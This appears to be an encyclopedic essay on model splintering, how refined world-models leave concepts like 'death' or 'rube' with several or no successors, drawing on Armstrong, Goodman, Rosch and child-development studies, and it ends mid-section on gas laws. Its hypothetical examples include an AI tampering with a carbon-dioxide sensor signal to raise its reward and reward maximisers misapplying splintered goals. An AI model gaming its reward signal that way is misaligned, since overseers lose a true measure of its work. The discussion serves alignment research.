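# Model splintering: how refining a model can make previously well-defined concepts ill-defined

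## What a model is, and how improving one can unsettle its concepts

Model splintering is the loss of a concept's clear meaning when a better model of the world replaces an older one. It usually happens because people recognise a thing by several features that have always appeared together, so nobody has had to decide which of them define the concept. Once the features appear separately, the concept can be defined in several ways that fit every past case but classify new cases differently. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term in 2020. He was concerned that people who build AI systems have to state their goals using concepts such as "human", "death" or "suffering", which may lose their clear meaning as the system's model of the world improves.

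### Death and the stopped heart

*Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), explains the idea with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, on their account, death meant that the heart had stopped. This was a sensible definition at the time, because anyone could check for a heartbeat and its absence came with the other features of death: the person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to replace a failing heart, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed and walking soon afterwards.

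A police AI trained on the old definition of death would arrest transplant surgeons, because it would count a death in every operation. Doctors avoided the equivalent mistake by changing the concept. They now generally define death as brain death and use "clinical death" for the older meaning. Franklin and colleagues expect that the definition would change again if anyone learned to reconstruct or heal a human brain.

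The history here is schematic, and the primer cites no medical or legal records for it. The example requires only that several signs of death once occurred together and that surgery later made it possible for some to occur without the others.

A *model* here consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which the model should hold, and probabilities that link some features to others. A *feature* is any property or quantity that the model can represent, such as whether the heart has stopped. An *environment* is one situation as described by the values of those features, for example one in which the heart has stopped, the person is permanently unresponsive, and the brain is decaying. The old definition of death relied on the probabilities. Permanent unresponsiveness was almost certain given a stopped heart, so one sign could stand in for the rest.

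In the 2026 post *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong points out that features belong to the model, not to the underlying reality. A wandering doctor may sort rocks into pretty and boring ones, or into those that block the path and those that don't. A geologist on the same hillside has a much richer set of features for rocks, and probably a poorer one for illnesses. Goals are also stated in terms of a model's features. "Save lives" and "make money" refer to lives and money, which are items in somebody's model, rather than to atoms.

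A *refinement* is a new model that covers everything the old one covered and does at least as well there, by some standard of accuracy or simplicity. The modern surgeon's model of death refines the older one. It handles ordinary corpses and ordinary living people just as well, and it also handles patients in the operating theatre. The old concept of death has no single obvious place in this better model, even though nobody made an error.

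A *successor* is a version of the old concept, stated in the refined model, that agrees with the old concept on all the old cases. Each of the three columns of answers below is a successor of "dead".

| Case | Heart has stopped | Permanently unresponsive | Brain decaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpse in 1850 | yes | yes | yes |
| Healthy person in 1850 | no | no | no |
| Transplant patient during the operation | yes | no | no |
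| Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | no | yes | yes |
| Patient whose decaying brain doctors later rebuild (imaginary) | no | no | yes |

In 1850 the only cases were those in the top two rows, so nobody could have told the columns apart by observation. In the transplant patient, the heart disagrees with the other two signs. Permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain still agree in every actual case in the table. They differ only in the imaginary last row, which is the further change predicted in the primer. A concept can therefore become ill-defined when some of its signs disagree, be repaired, and become ill-defined again when others disagree.

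A *reward function* is a rule that expresses a goal by assigning a number to each environment. For an AI system meant to prevent deaths, the rule might subtract one point for every person who dies. This rule has one meaning in the old model but at least three in the refined model, depending on which column defines "dies". A system that maximised the version based on the heart would try to keep patients out of surgery. Everyone agrees that the patient on the operating table is alive. Whether the old concept already included that judgement or people added it later is a separate dispute with its own literature.

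### Wider coverage and finer distinctions

A model can change by covering new situations, such as the new kind of patient that heart surgery created. It can also change by distinguishing situations that it used to treat as the same. The two changes often happen together and are easy to confuse, but they have different effects.

Suppose a village doctor in 1850 learns to examine brain tissue. Her model gains a new feature, which lets her state a new definition of death. This causes no problem, because every body that passes the old test also passes the new one. Finer distinctions give the concept more possible definitions, but those definitions disagree only when a new kind of case appears.

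New cases cause a different failure when the model is not refined. Suppose the police AI records nothing about a patient's body except heartbeats. Its model then treats a transplant patient and a corpse as the same environment, so the system makes the arrest without detecting the ambiguity that the surgeon's model contains. A system with a richer model might at least detect that its instructions now had more than one meaning.

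Splintering is related to an older topic in machine learning, *distribution shift*, in which a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. Franklin and colleagues treat splintering as a variation on that problem. They imagine a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets is the background color, so the classifier may well learn to tell white from green, and it will then fail on wolves and foxes in new habitats. People spot the mistake because they have a wider range of cases in mind. But the classifier's own features need not have changed when it meets a wolf on grass. The data has shifted, and the refinement, if there is one, is in the model held by the people watching. The two problems overlap a great deal but are not the same, and a remedy that relies on a system noticing a change in its own model will not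 help a system whose model has not changed.

### One successor, several or none

Refining a model can leave a concept with one successor, several, or none. Only the last two cases are splintering.

The village doctor's new knowledge of brains leaves "dead" with one successor. She can write the definition in more than one way, but every version gives the same verdict on every case her model allows. Transplant surgery leaves the concept with several successors. A concept can also have no successor. In the sequel to *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) notes, for another purpose, that science refined the concept of heat but discarded vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special force that dead matter lacks. The better model still includes heat, but nothing in it corresponds to the vital force.

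Vitalism is a slightly awkward example, because "alive" still picks out the organisms to which a vitalist would have ascribed the force. The new model lacks only the force itself, which was supposed to be the explanation. A worthwhile successor to a concept has to agree with it on the old cases, and it also has to be simple to state and free of arbitrary exceptions. Without this second requirement, every concept would have a successor, since anybody can list the old cases and attach arbitrary verdicts to the new ones. The exact definition of splintering has to include the requirement, which is the hardest part of the definition to make precise.

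In ordinary science, losing a concept altogether is often progress, as when biologists dropped the vital force. Armstrong argues that goals do not allow the same freedom. A system told to avoid human suffering cannot drop "suffering" just because physics does not need the concept. *Value generalisation 2*, another of his posts from 2026, explains why. We can test a model of how the world behaves against observation, so we can add or drop its concepts as the predictions require. A sufficiently powerful system might model everything at the level of atoms and never use the concept "human". Values have no comparable test, and something has to fill the role of "human" in the goal even when the concept is no longer useful for prediction. This argument seems right, but it shows only that a goal needs some successor to the concept, not which one to pick.

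Franklin and colleagues think that splintering is widespread. They point to parliaments, which spend much of their effort clarifying concepts for novel situations, and to dictionaries, whose editors regularly revise their definitions. They also argue that every human concept, except those that mathematics can formalise, stands for a collection of correlated features, and that correlations can fail. This argument supports the claim that almost any everyday concept *could* splinter, but the examples are weaker evidence about how often it happens. An editor may widen a dictionary entry because every speaker already extends the word in the same way, which is a refinement with one successor. A revision counts as splintering only if it involves a choice between versions that the old usage left open, or the discovery that no version will work.

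### Where the term comes from

Peter de Blanc described the problem in a 2011 paper, before it was called model splintering. He asked what happens to an artificial agent's goal when the goal is defined in terms of the agent's model of the world and the agent then adopts a different model. He called this an *ontological crisis* (an ontology is the set of things a model includes) and proposed a way to translate the goal by matching the old model's states to the new model's.

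De Blanc had written about an agent that replaces its model and then has to work out what its goal means in the new one. In an August 2020 post, Armstrong gave the name "model splintering" to a broader problem. He argued that the same difficulty arises throughout AI safety, including in proposals for controlling a system that work in the situation their designers imagined but lose their meaning outside it. He also wanted researchers to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, whereas most theoretical work had focused on how closely a model approaches some ideal.

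In the early discussions one phrase had to do several jobs. Armstrong later published a post with Rebecca Gorman that separated four terms. They define them for a *world-model*, meaning the model that an agent holds of the world:

- *Model splintering* is the breakdown of features and concepts in the passage from one world-model to another. "Dead" comes to have three versions.
- *Value splintering* is what happens to a goal or reward function as a result. "Prevent deaths" no longer picks out one policy for the operating theatre.
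- *Concept extrapolation* is the extension of a concept from one world-model to another. Doctors settle on brain death.
- *Value extrapolation* is concept extrapolation where the concept expresses a goal. A system whose purpose is to prevent deaths takes up the new definition and carries on.

The terms thus pair each problem with the name of its solution, although naming a solution is some way short of having one.

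In Armstrong and Gorman's main example of value splintering, detectors spread over the Earth's surface supply a reward signal for lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Normally the signal tracks the amount of gas. If the system tampers with the signal, the reward goes up but the amount of gas doesn't change. They observe that this failure can be described as a breakdown in the concept of measured carbon dioxide, in the link between the gas and the reward, or in the link between the reward and the signal. They don't choose between these descriptions because they think most labels stand for bundles of correlated features, so there may be no fact about *which* concept splintered, even when something clearly did.

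The two of them continued the work at Aligned AI, their start-up in Oxford, and shifted their emphasis from the problem to the remedy. In 2022, Armstrong was interviewed about concept extrapolation in episode 18 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The examples were the concept of mass after one learns that special relativity is true, and the concept of a hot dog after one sees a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread. The primer followed in June 2023, with Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton as co-authors. Its definition of splintering is looser than the earlier ones. Franklin and colleagues equate splintering with the change in the environment in one place, and with the separation of correlated features that the change causes in another.

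Armstrong returned to the subject in 2026, replacing the term "value extrapolation" with *value generalisation*. *Value generalisation 2* distinguishes three ways of attempting it. In naive generalisation, a system only extends the categories it already has, as the police AI does with its heartbeats. In guided generalisation, people supply the good judgement by repeatedly correcting the system. In explicit generalisation, the system itself can extend concepts robustly from its training data, much as people do, and human oversight is helpful but not essential. Armstrong does not think current systems can do this, and he wants to build ones that can.

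The new posts still use the term "model splintering", but its meaning has drifted. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* applies it to the move to a new model with new features, in which earlier goals are "no longer necessarily well-defined". The word "necessarily" means that the goal may also survive the move intact. In the sequel, Armstrong describes updating features "across model splinterings", and one of his examples is heat, which stayed well-defined when the model changed. In this usage, almost any substantial change of model is a splintering, even if no concept breaks. The narrower sense, in which a concept splinters only if it has no single natural successor in the refined model, is closer to the definition he gave with Gorman. It is also more useful, because it separates the concepts that need a decision from those that carry over without one.

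## A category with one definition that comes to have several

An invented example allows exact counting, which the example of death does not, because nobody can list every case that a doctor in 1850 had to judge. In *Disguised Queries*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an imaginary factory job sorting objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Blue eggs are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices other differences. Bleggs have fur, give a little under the hand, glow in the dark and contain the metal vanadium. Rubes are smooth and hard, do not glow, and contain palladium.

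Armstrong borrowed this factory to show how a concept splinters. Suppose the belt has carried 100 rubes and 100 bleggs, all fitting the pattern, and the manager wants a machine to report the number of rubes. That number can serve as the machine's reward function. Counting the red objects gives 100, and so does counting the smooth objects, the cubes, the dark objects or the objects with palladium inside. The manager may have had color in mind, but counting by shape would have given the same number.

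### More features, same count

Suppose a model has only two features, color and surface, and in it red objects are always smooth and blue objects are always furred. A refined model adds shape and glow. Four features with two values each allow 16 kinds of object, including blue cubes and furry red eggs, but only rubes (red, smooth, cube-shaped and dark) and bleggs (blue, furred, egg-shaped and glowing) have a nonzero probability. The new rules "count the cubes" and "count the dark objects" therefore give the same count as the old rules, 100.

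The rules can also be mixed by giving each object α points for being red, β for being smooth, γ for being a cube and δ for being dark. A rube scores α + β + γ + δ and a blegg scores 0, so any four weights that add up to 1 reproduce the old count. Infinitely many rules therefore give the same count as long as the belt carries only rubes and bleggs.

Dividing a feature more finely is equally harmless. Suppose a better lamp reveals that 90 of the rubes are plain red and 10 are reddish purple, while some of the bleggs are bluish purple. The old word "red" covered both reddish shades, so its successor is "red or reddish purple", which still gives 100. A rule that counts only the plain red objects gives 90, so it gets ten of the old cases wrong and is not a successor. The refinement leaves the concept intact, as it did with "dead" when the village doctor learned to examine brains.

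### Objects that separate the rules

If the belt then delivers five red, furred, dark cubes, the counts of red objects, cubes and dark objects rise to 105 while the count of smooth objects stays at 100, so the manager's order has two answers. In Armstrong's example, a single furred rube in a world of a billion ordinary rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to make the rules disagree, although the difference may be too small for anyone to care about.

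He also describes a much stranger rule. A human supervisor labels the 200 original objects by looking only at their color, and the machine, which records all four features, has to infer what the labels mean. It might learn to give 1 point for being a cube, 0.5 for being smooth and 0.5 for being dark, and to subtract 1 point for being red. A rube then scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and a blegg scores 0. This rule classifies all 200 objects correctly, even though it counts redness, the only feature the supervisor used to identify rubes, as evidence against being a rube.

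The table adds three blue, smooth, dark cubes and two red, furred, glowing eggs to the five furred cubes. Each entry is the score for one object, and the bottom row gives the totals for all ten objects.

| Kind of object | Number | Red | Smooth | Cube | Dark | Odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
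| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 210 | 107 | 103 | 108 | 108 | 106.5 |

"Cube" and "dark" still apply to exactly the same objects, so only some of the concept's possible definitions have diverged. A machine that maximized the odd rule would prefer a blue cube to an ordinary rube, and would use resources to keep red eggs off the belt.

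Two rules can produce equal totals and still classify objects differently. If the only new objects on the belt had been five blue, smooth, dark cubes and five red, furred, glowing eggs, the red count and the smooth count would both have been 105, but the two rules would have classified all ten new objects differently.

A little algebra explains why the original labels cannot expose the odd rule. Any rule of this type has the form

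score = b + w₁·red + w₂·smooth + w₃·cube + w₄·dark,

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every blegg gives the equation b = 0. Every rube gives b + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1. That makes two equations for five unknowns, and a million more rubes would only repeat an equation the machine already has. A single label on a *new* kind of object is worth more. If the supervisor calls the red, furred, dark cube a rube, then w₁ + w₃ + w₄ = 1, which forces w₂ to be 0. This eliminates both the odd rule and "count the smooth". Calling it a blegg would force w₂ to be 1, which eliminates the odd rule along with "count the red", "count the cubes" and "count the dark".

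Weighted sums are only a small part of the difficulty, because a yes-or-no rule can give either answer for each of the 14 kinds of object that never appeared. This means 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rules classify every object on the original belt correctly.

Poor viewing conditions would not expose the odd rule either. Suppose the machine can see only that an object is red. Its model still links red to cube, smooth and dark, so it fills in those features and arrives at a score of 1, despite the rule's negative weight on red. Armstrong uses this case to show that a badly wrong rule can keep giving right answers as long as the old correlations hold. If the machine learned that a tenth of red objects were furred, glowing eggs and the rest were rubes, its estimate for the same object would fall to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

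### Rules with arbitrary exceptions

The odd rule at least treats objects with the same features alike, but some rules don't even do that. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* to show how bad the problem could get. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examined it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is green, so if the date lies in the future, every one of them is also grue. The past evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two claims disagree about the color of emeralds first examined on or after that date.

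The same problem arises in the factory. Suppose object number 201 is an ordinary rube in every respect, including its palladium. The rules "count the red objects" and "count the red objects, except number 201" both fit the 200 earlier objects but give different answers for this one. If splintering required only two rules that fit all the earlier objects and differ on the new one, every concept would splinter whenever a new object arrived, even an ordinary one.

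The requirement that a successor be simple to state excludes such contrived rivals. Armstrong calls a reward function that meets this requirement a *natural refactoring* of the old one. A rule with an exception for object 201 fails because the exception makes it longer without describing the object. The odd rule probably fails too, since it uses four terms where one would do. "Red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" all meet the requirement and are equally short. This tie makes the furred cube a case of splintering, unlike the ordinary 201st rube.

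Goodman objected to appeals to simplicity by pairing "grue" with "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would find our word contrived. Simplicity therefore depends on the features one starts with. This hardly matters in the factory, where everyone starts with colors and shapes, but it matters more when a machine has learned its own features and nobody knows what they are.

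### Agreement without a shared feature

Suppose the day inspector notices only color and surface, the night inspector notices only shape and glow, and they agree about all 200 objects. This agreement is evidence only that they will agree about typical rubes and bleggs, not that they have the same concept.

The two inspectors would disagree about a red, smooth, glowing egg. The day inspector sees a perfect rube and the night inspector sees a perfect blegg, and neither has any reason for doubt. A different object could leave both of them unsure. Armstrong's talk slides, *"Generalised" models*, place a red, dark, furred egg containing vanadium between the two categories, with a question mark above it. To the day inspector, it is red like a rube but furred like a blegg. To the night inspector, it is dark like a rube but egg-shaped like a blegg. Two of its five features match a rube and three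 match a blegg, but the old practice has no rule that the majority decides or that each feature counts equally.

Neither inspector looks inside the objects. If the factory wants the objects for their metal, a delivery of red, smooth, dark cubes full of vanadium would pass both inspections, and it would show that all four visible features had been proxies for the metal.

### How people's own categories are built

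The invented factory has perfect correlations, and real categories might be nothing like it. In a book chapter on the principles of categorization, Rosch argued that the perceived world does have structure of this general sort, because attributes do not combine arbitrarily. Earlier, in *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) measured how far members of ordinary categories share attributes.

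They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 members each, and asked 400 students to list attributes. Each student had a minute and a half per item, and each item went to 20 students. Two judges then removed clear falsehoods and credited items with attributes that students had left out. Four of the categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of these universal attributes were useless as definitions because they also applied to things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of many other foods.

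Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, and scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. They called this score *family resemblance*, after Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word covers may overlap like the members of a family without all sharing any one feature. The scores correlated closely with how typical other students had judged each member to be, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

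The five most typical vehicles were the car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train, and they shared 36 attributes. The five least typical were the horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator, and they shared two. Rosch and Mervis think this contrast explains why people who heard about the results kept insisting that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one that had no counterexamples. If people think of cars and trucks when they hear "vehicle", the word will seem to have a definition because those examples share so many attributes.

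Someone who tries to define a concept by thinking of good examples is considering cases where its features occur together. The feeling that a concept has one clear definition is therefore poor evidence about how it will apply to unusual cases.

Rosch and Mervis could not establish causes by surveying existing categories, so they also built artificial ones from strings of letters. Thirty students learned to tell apart two categories of six strings each, and no letter occurred in all six strings of a category. In one version, some strings shared more letters with the rest of their category than others did. Students made an average of 2.4 errors on the strings with the most overlap and 9.5 on those with the least, and later recognized the strings with the most overlap faster (532 against 765 milliseconds). When every string in a category overlapped equally with the rest, these differences disappeared.

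A further experiment kept that even-handed category but changed the other one, so that some strings in the unchanged category now shared letters with the other category. Those strings became harder to learn, and students rated them as worse examples. How good an example a string was therefore depended partly on the alternatives students had to distinguish it from. Similarly, the smoothness of a rube takes on new importance when furred cubes appear.

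Rosch and Mervis connect their measure to *cue validity*, which is the number of times a cue occurs with a category divided by the number of times it occurs across all the relevant categories. On the original belt, the validity of "red" as a cue for "rube" is 100/100 = 1. After the five red, furred, dark cubes arrive, it is 105/105 = 1 if they are rubes and 100/105, or about 0.95, if they are bleggs. We have to classify the new cubes before we can calculate the new value, so we cannot use that value to classify them.

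Everyday categories such as "furniture" are also less sharply defined than "rube". *Natural categories* (1978) reports a study in which thirty college students made 540 decisions about category membership, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated them in a second session. They agreed about typical members, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated things, such as cucumbers as furniture. On the cases in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. The disagreement over bookends arises without a new model or a new kind of object, so it is ordinary vagueness. Splintering in the narrow sense starts from a concept that gave clear answers throughout its old range, and many everyday words gave clear answers only for typical cases.

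### Weight and density in childhood

Children sometimes split one concept into two, which psychologists call *differentiation*. In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) studied this process in 78 children aged three to nine. They took their approach from the history of science, where a single thermal concept once covered what physicists now separate into heat and temperature.

They looked for objects that would be judged differently under two possible concepts. Earlier researchers had suggested that young children confuse size with weight. Smith and colleagues gave each child eight cubes, four of which were either small and heavy or large and light, and asked which would fit into a box and which would make a foam bridge collapse onto a toy alligator. The children made only 11 errors in 624 answers about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but the error rate was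 slightly *lower* on the cubes whose size and weight conflicted (10% against 14%), so even the three-year-olds had separate concepts of size and weight.

The results for weight and density were different. The children learned that steel objects are heavy for their size and aluminum objects are light for theirs, and were corrected as they practiced. They then sorted ten blocks, all covered in yellow paper, into a steel family and an aluminum family. Two small steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams, while two large aluminum blocks weighed 263 and 300 grams, so anyone who sorted by weight alone would get at least some of these four wrong. These four blocks accounted for 85% of all errors.

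Most of the three- and four-year-olds sorted purely by weight. Half of the five-year-olds, and slightly more than half of the six- and seven-year-olds, allowed for size with some blocks but went by weight alone with others. Across all the density tasks, Smith and colleagues classified 46 of the 78 children as having a single undifferentiated concept of weight and density, including 15 of the 18 five-year-olds. By age eight or nine, most children distinguished the two.

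Children with this pattern of mixed answers tended to place a difficult block correctly if they had recently handled a block of similar size made of the other metal. The gap since that block averaged 1.8 blocks before a correct answer and 3.1 before a wrong one. Some children also made the reverse mistake. When asked which of two cylinders was heavier, they chose the smaller, denser one although the larger one weighed more. Eleven children showed signs that density was influencing their judgments of weight in this way. Eight of them were among the 46, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session.

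Another test nearly repeated the factory's training problem by accident. Before asking which object in a pair was made of "a heavier kind of stuff", the experimenters let the children compare brass, aluminum and wooden cylinders of equal size. When objects are the same size, the heavier one is always denser, so a child could interpret the question as "which is heavier?" and get every comparison right. The test then included pairs in which the larger cylinder weighed more but was made of the less dense material. None of the five-year-olds consistently answered by density, compared with a third of the six- and seven-year-olds and three quarters of the oldest group.

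The younger children might instead have had both concepts and found the calculation hard. To recognize a small steel block as steel, a child has to see that the larger aluminum block, though heavier, is not heavy enough for its size to be steel too. Smith and colleagues accept a similar explanation for the oldest children, some of whom answered perfectly when they could see the materials but made mistakes when paper covered them. They reject it for the younger children, because weight affected their answers too often to look like an occasional slip. This seems reasonable, though the evidence is weaker for any individual child than for the group, since a few inconsistent answers can have several causes.

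The undifferentiated concept resembles "rube" in that one word covers two properties that later have to be distinguished. But "rube" applied correctly to every object on the original belt, whereas the child applies "heavy" inconsistently even to familiar objects, which for a five-year-old include small heavy things and large light ones. The child's concept therefore cannot have a successor, because no concept can agree with a child who applied "heavy" in two incompatible ways to the same sort of block. Older children also keep both weight and density and use them for different purposes, while the factory manager has one order to fill and needs one number.

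Smith and colleagues draw on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who denied that undifferentiated concepts are confused in themselves. In his account, such a concept can be consistent within its own theory and causes trouble only when people apply it to situations that the theory handles badly. That account describes "rube" rather well, but it describes the children less well because the situations that caused them trouble were so ordinary.

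Teaching can help with the change. TERC's *Explaining the weight of objects*, a report on later classroom work, says that at the start of third grade very few children explained a difference in weight between two covered cylinders by suggesting that they contained different materials. They were more likely to guess that one was hollow. By the end of the year, most children in the teaching program considered the material, although some now mentioned it even when a difference in volume was enough to explain the difference in weight.

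Children's ideas about very small things are a closer example of a concept that worked well enough within its range. Smith and colleagues found that young children judged weight mainly by feel. For handheld objects, feel and the balance scale usually agree, but not always. Many of the children thought a small piece of steel was heavier than a large piece of aluminum until the balance showed that they weighed the same. A grain of rice is too light to feel. Three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds interviewed said that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, while three quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. Almost half of the younger group also denied that adding one small piece of playdough to a ball or one grain of rice to a pile would make it any heavier, though they all agreed that a large chunk or many grains would.

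## The formal definition of splintering

The transplant patient and the furred red cube raise the same problem, and Armstrong defined splintering broadly enough to cover both. The definition had to apply to very different kinds of model. Newton's mechanics describes motion in continuous time, many machine learning models advance one step at a time, and the ideal gas law does not involve time at all. On his account, all of these models let someone who knows some facts work out others, at least as probabilities, and the definition assumes little more than that.

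### Features, environments and probabilities

A model is a triple M = (F, E, Q), where F is its set of features, E is its set of environments, and Q supplies the probabilities.

Each feature has a label and a set of possible values. "The universe is open" is either true or false, and "the temperature" is a positive number. Many features need inputs, such as a place and a time ("the temperature in room 3 at 12:01"). White light has many frequencies and no height, so Armstrong treats a feature as a relation, which can pair an input with one value, several or none.

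He uses *world* to mean any combination of values that the features could express, even one that makes no sense. A model whose only feature is a thermometer reading of low, medium or high has 2³ = 8 worlds, because each reading can apply or fail to apply. These include one world with no reading and one with all three. The set E contains only the worlds in which the model should hold, here the three with exactly one reading. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes worlds with extreme speeds, energies or gravitational fields.

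Q gives the probability that an environment belongs to one set, given that it belongs to another:

Q(E₁ | E₂) = Q(E₁ ∩ E₂) / Q(E₂).

One example is the ideal gas law, pV = ngT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and g the gas constant (usually written R, but R stands for a reward function here). Anyone who knows three of the four variables can calculate the fourth. Estimating the pressure from the volume alone requires prior expectations about the amount and the temperature, which many models don't supply. Armstrong allows for this by letting Q leave some probabilities undefined.

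The labels carry no meaning in this scheme. Temperature and the frequency of a light wave both take positive numbers as values, so without their labels they are the same object. Armstrong expects Q to supply much of the missing meaning, because a feature that obeys the gas law has a definite role whatever its label. But the gas law alone can't distinguish pressure from volume, because swapping their labels leaves the law unchanged. The model would need further facts, such as what a gauge responds to, for Q to distinguish them.

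### Translating new descriptions into old ones

Let M* = (F*, E*, Q*) be a candidate for a better model. To compare it with M, we identify the environments in E* that are old cases under new descriptions, and call this set E*₀. A function q maps each environment in E*₀ to its old description in E, usually by dropping the features that M lacked. For each environment in E, q must map at least one environment in E*₀ to it, so that the new model covers everything the old one did. Several environments in E*₀ can share an old description. For example, corpses with different brain injuries were all described simply as corpses in 1850.

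The map also lets us use the new model to answer the old model's questions:

Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that q sends into E₁. M* is a refinement of M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. Armstrong does not fix the mix.

He also takes E*₀ as given, although it can determine whether an object counts as a new case. The red, smooth, glowing egg that the day and night inspectors disagreed about is an example. Suppose the old model records only color and surface, and the refined model adds shape and glow. If q drops the added features from every object it can, the egg becomes "red and smooth", which is the old description of a rube. The egg then counts as an old case, and the refined model has to treat it as a rube. If E*₀ contains only objects like those on the original belt, the egg is a new case,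 and whether it is a rube remains open. The formalism can represent either choice but gives no reason to prefer one.

### From refactoring to splintering

Let R be a reward function on the old environments. A reward function R* on the refined model is a *refactoring* of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

The equation constrains R* only on E*₀, so R* can take any value elsewhere in E*. If E*₀ is the whole of E*, the equation fixes R* everywhere and exactly one refactoring exists. A reward function can therefore splinter only if q leaves at least one environment untranslated, so finer distinctions alone are not enough.

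M* *splinters* R if R has no *natural* refactoring on M* or more than one, where a natural refactoring is one that is also simple to state. Armstrong extends this to features using indicators. An indicator is a reward function that gives 1 if the feature's value falls in a chosen set and 0 otherwise. A refinement splinters a feature if it splinters one of the feature's indicators, and it splinters a model if it splinters at least one of the model's features.

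That last condition is easy to meet, because a model splinters as soon as one of its features does, and a model of an economy might have thousands of features. On this definition, special relativity splinters the whole of Newtonian mechanics because it splinters the concept of mass. It is usually more informative to name the feature or reward function that has splintered.

Armstrong also gave a looser version that tolerates small errors, and he admitted it was full of caveats. The version below is a reconstruction from his remarks about those caveats, not his wording. R∘q means "apply q, then R".

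- R* is a natural refactoring of R if R* ≈ R∘q on the old cases and R* has a simple definition in terms of features that are simple themselves.
- M* splinters R if R has two natural refactorings, R* and R*′, with R* ≉ R*′.

The strict version counts a concept with no successor, such as the vital force, as splintered, while the loose version requires rival successors. The two also treat impossible objects differently. Blue cubes have zero probability on the original belt, but "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" still give different results for them, so the strict version, taken literally, already allows two natural refactorings. Armstrong denies that the reward function has splintered at this point, because the rules agree on everything that could occur. The most useful definition combines the two versions: a refinement splinters R if R has no natural refactoring, or has two that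 differ noticeably on environments of nonzero probability.

### Kinds of refinement

Armstrong lists eight kinds of change, the last two of which are splinterings.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-improvement | Better probabilities, with the same features and environments | Predicting how light bends from the sine of its angle instead of the angle |
| Environment extension | More environments, with the same features and the same probabilities on the old environments | Moving from a training environment to a broader test |
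| Natural extension | More environments, to which a simple rule for the probabilities carries over | Taking Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system |
| Non-independent feature extension | New features, which may affect the old ones | Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics |
| Independent feature extension | New features that make no difference to the old predictions | Adding mild rotation to planets that never collide |
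| Feature refinement | New features that allow a better law | Replacing the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation |
| Feature splintering | No single natural way to match all the new environments to old ones | A smile comes apart from happiness |
| Reward function splintering | No single natural extension of the reward function to the new environments | Counting rubes after furred cubes arrive |

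Light passing from air into water illustrates the first row. At 10°, the sine rule and a rule that makes the new angle proportional to the old one both give 7.5°. At 60°, the proportional rule gives 45.1° and the sine rule gives 40.6°. The sine rule is more accurate, but the angles mean the same thing in both rules.

Under the strict definition, a Q-improvement cannot splinter a reward function. Armstrong treats every infinite set as a very large finite one, and a map from part of a finite set onto the whole set must use every member. So if E* = E, q translates every environment and the reward function has exactly one refactoring. An independent feature extension cannot splinter it either, because Armstrong requires q to translate every environment in that case. For example, a planet that rotates in the refined model still has a description in the old model, which omits the rotation.

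The risk is most obvious for environment extensions, because all their new environments lie outside E*₀. Natural extensions are a special case in which the probabilities have an obvious continuation. For example, Newton's laws predict both the fall of an apple and the orbit of Mars. But a goal may not have a continuation even when the probabilities do. If a goal refers to "down", someone has to decide what "down" means halfway between two planets.

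### Compressed gases

The van der Waals equation, which improves on the ideal gas law, shows a refinement that divides one kind of case into many and leaves the concept intact. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds two constants for each gas:

p = ngT / (V − nb) − an² / V².

The constant b is the volume that the molecules of one mole take up, which leaves less room for them to move and raises the pressure. The constant a measures the attraction between molecules, which lowers it. Typical values are b = 0.0391 and a = 1.39 for nitrogen, and b = 0.0427 and a = 3.59 for carbon dioxide, in units of liters, moles and atmospheres. With g = 0.08206, one mole at 300 kelvin has these pressures:

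| Volume | Ideal gas law | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.62 liters | 1.000 atm | 0.999 atm | 0.996 atm |
| 1 liter | 24.6 atm | 24.2 atm | 22.1 atm |

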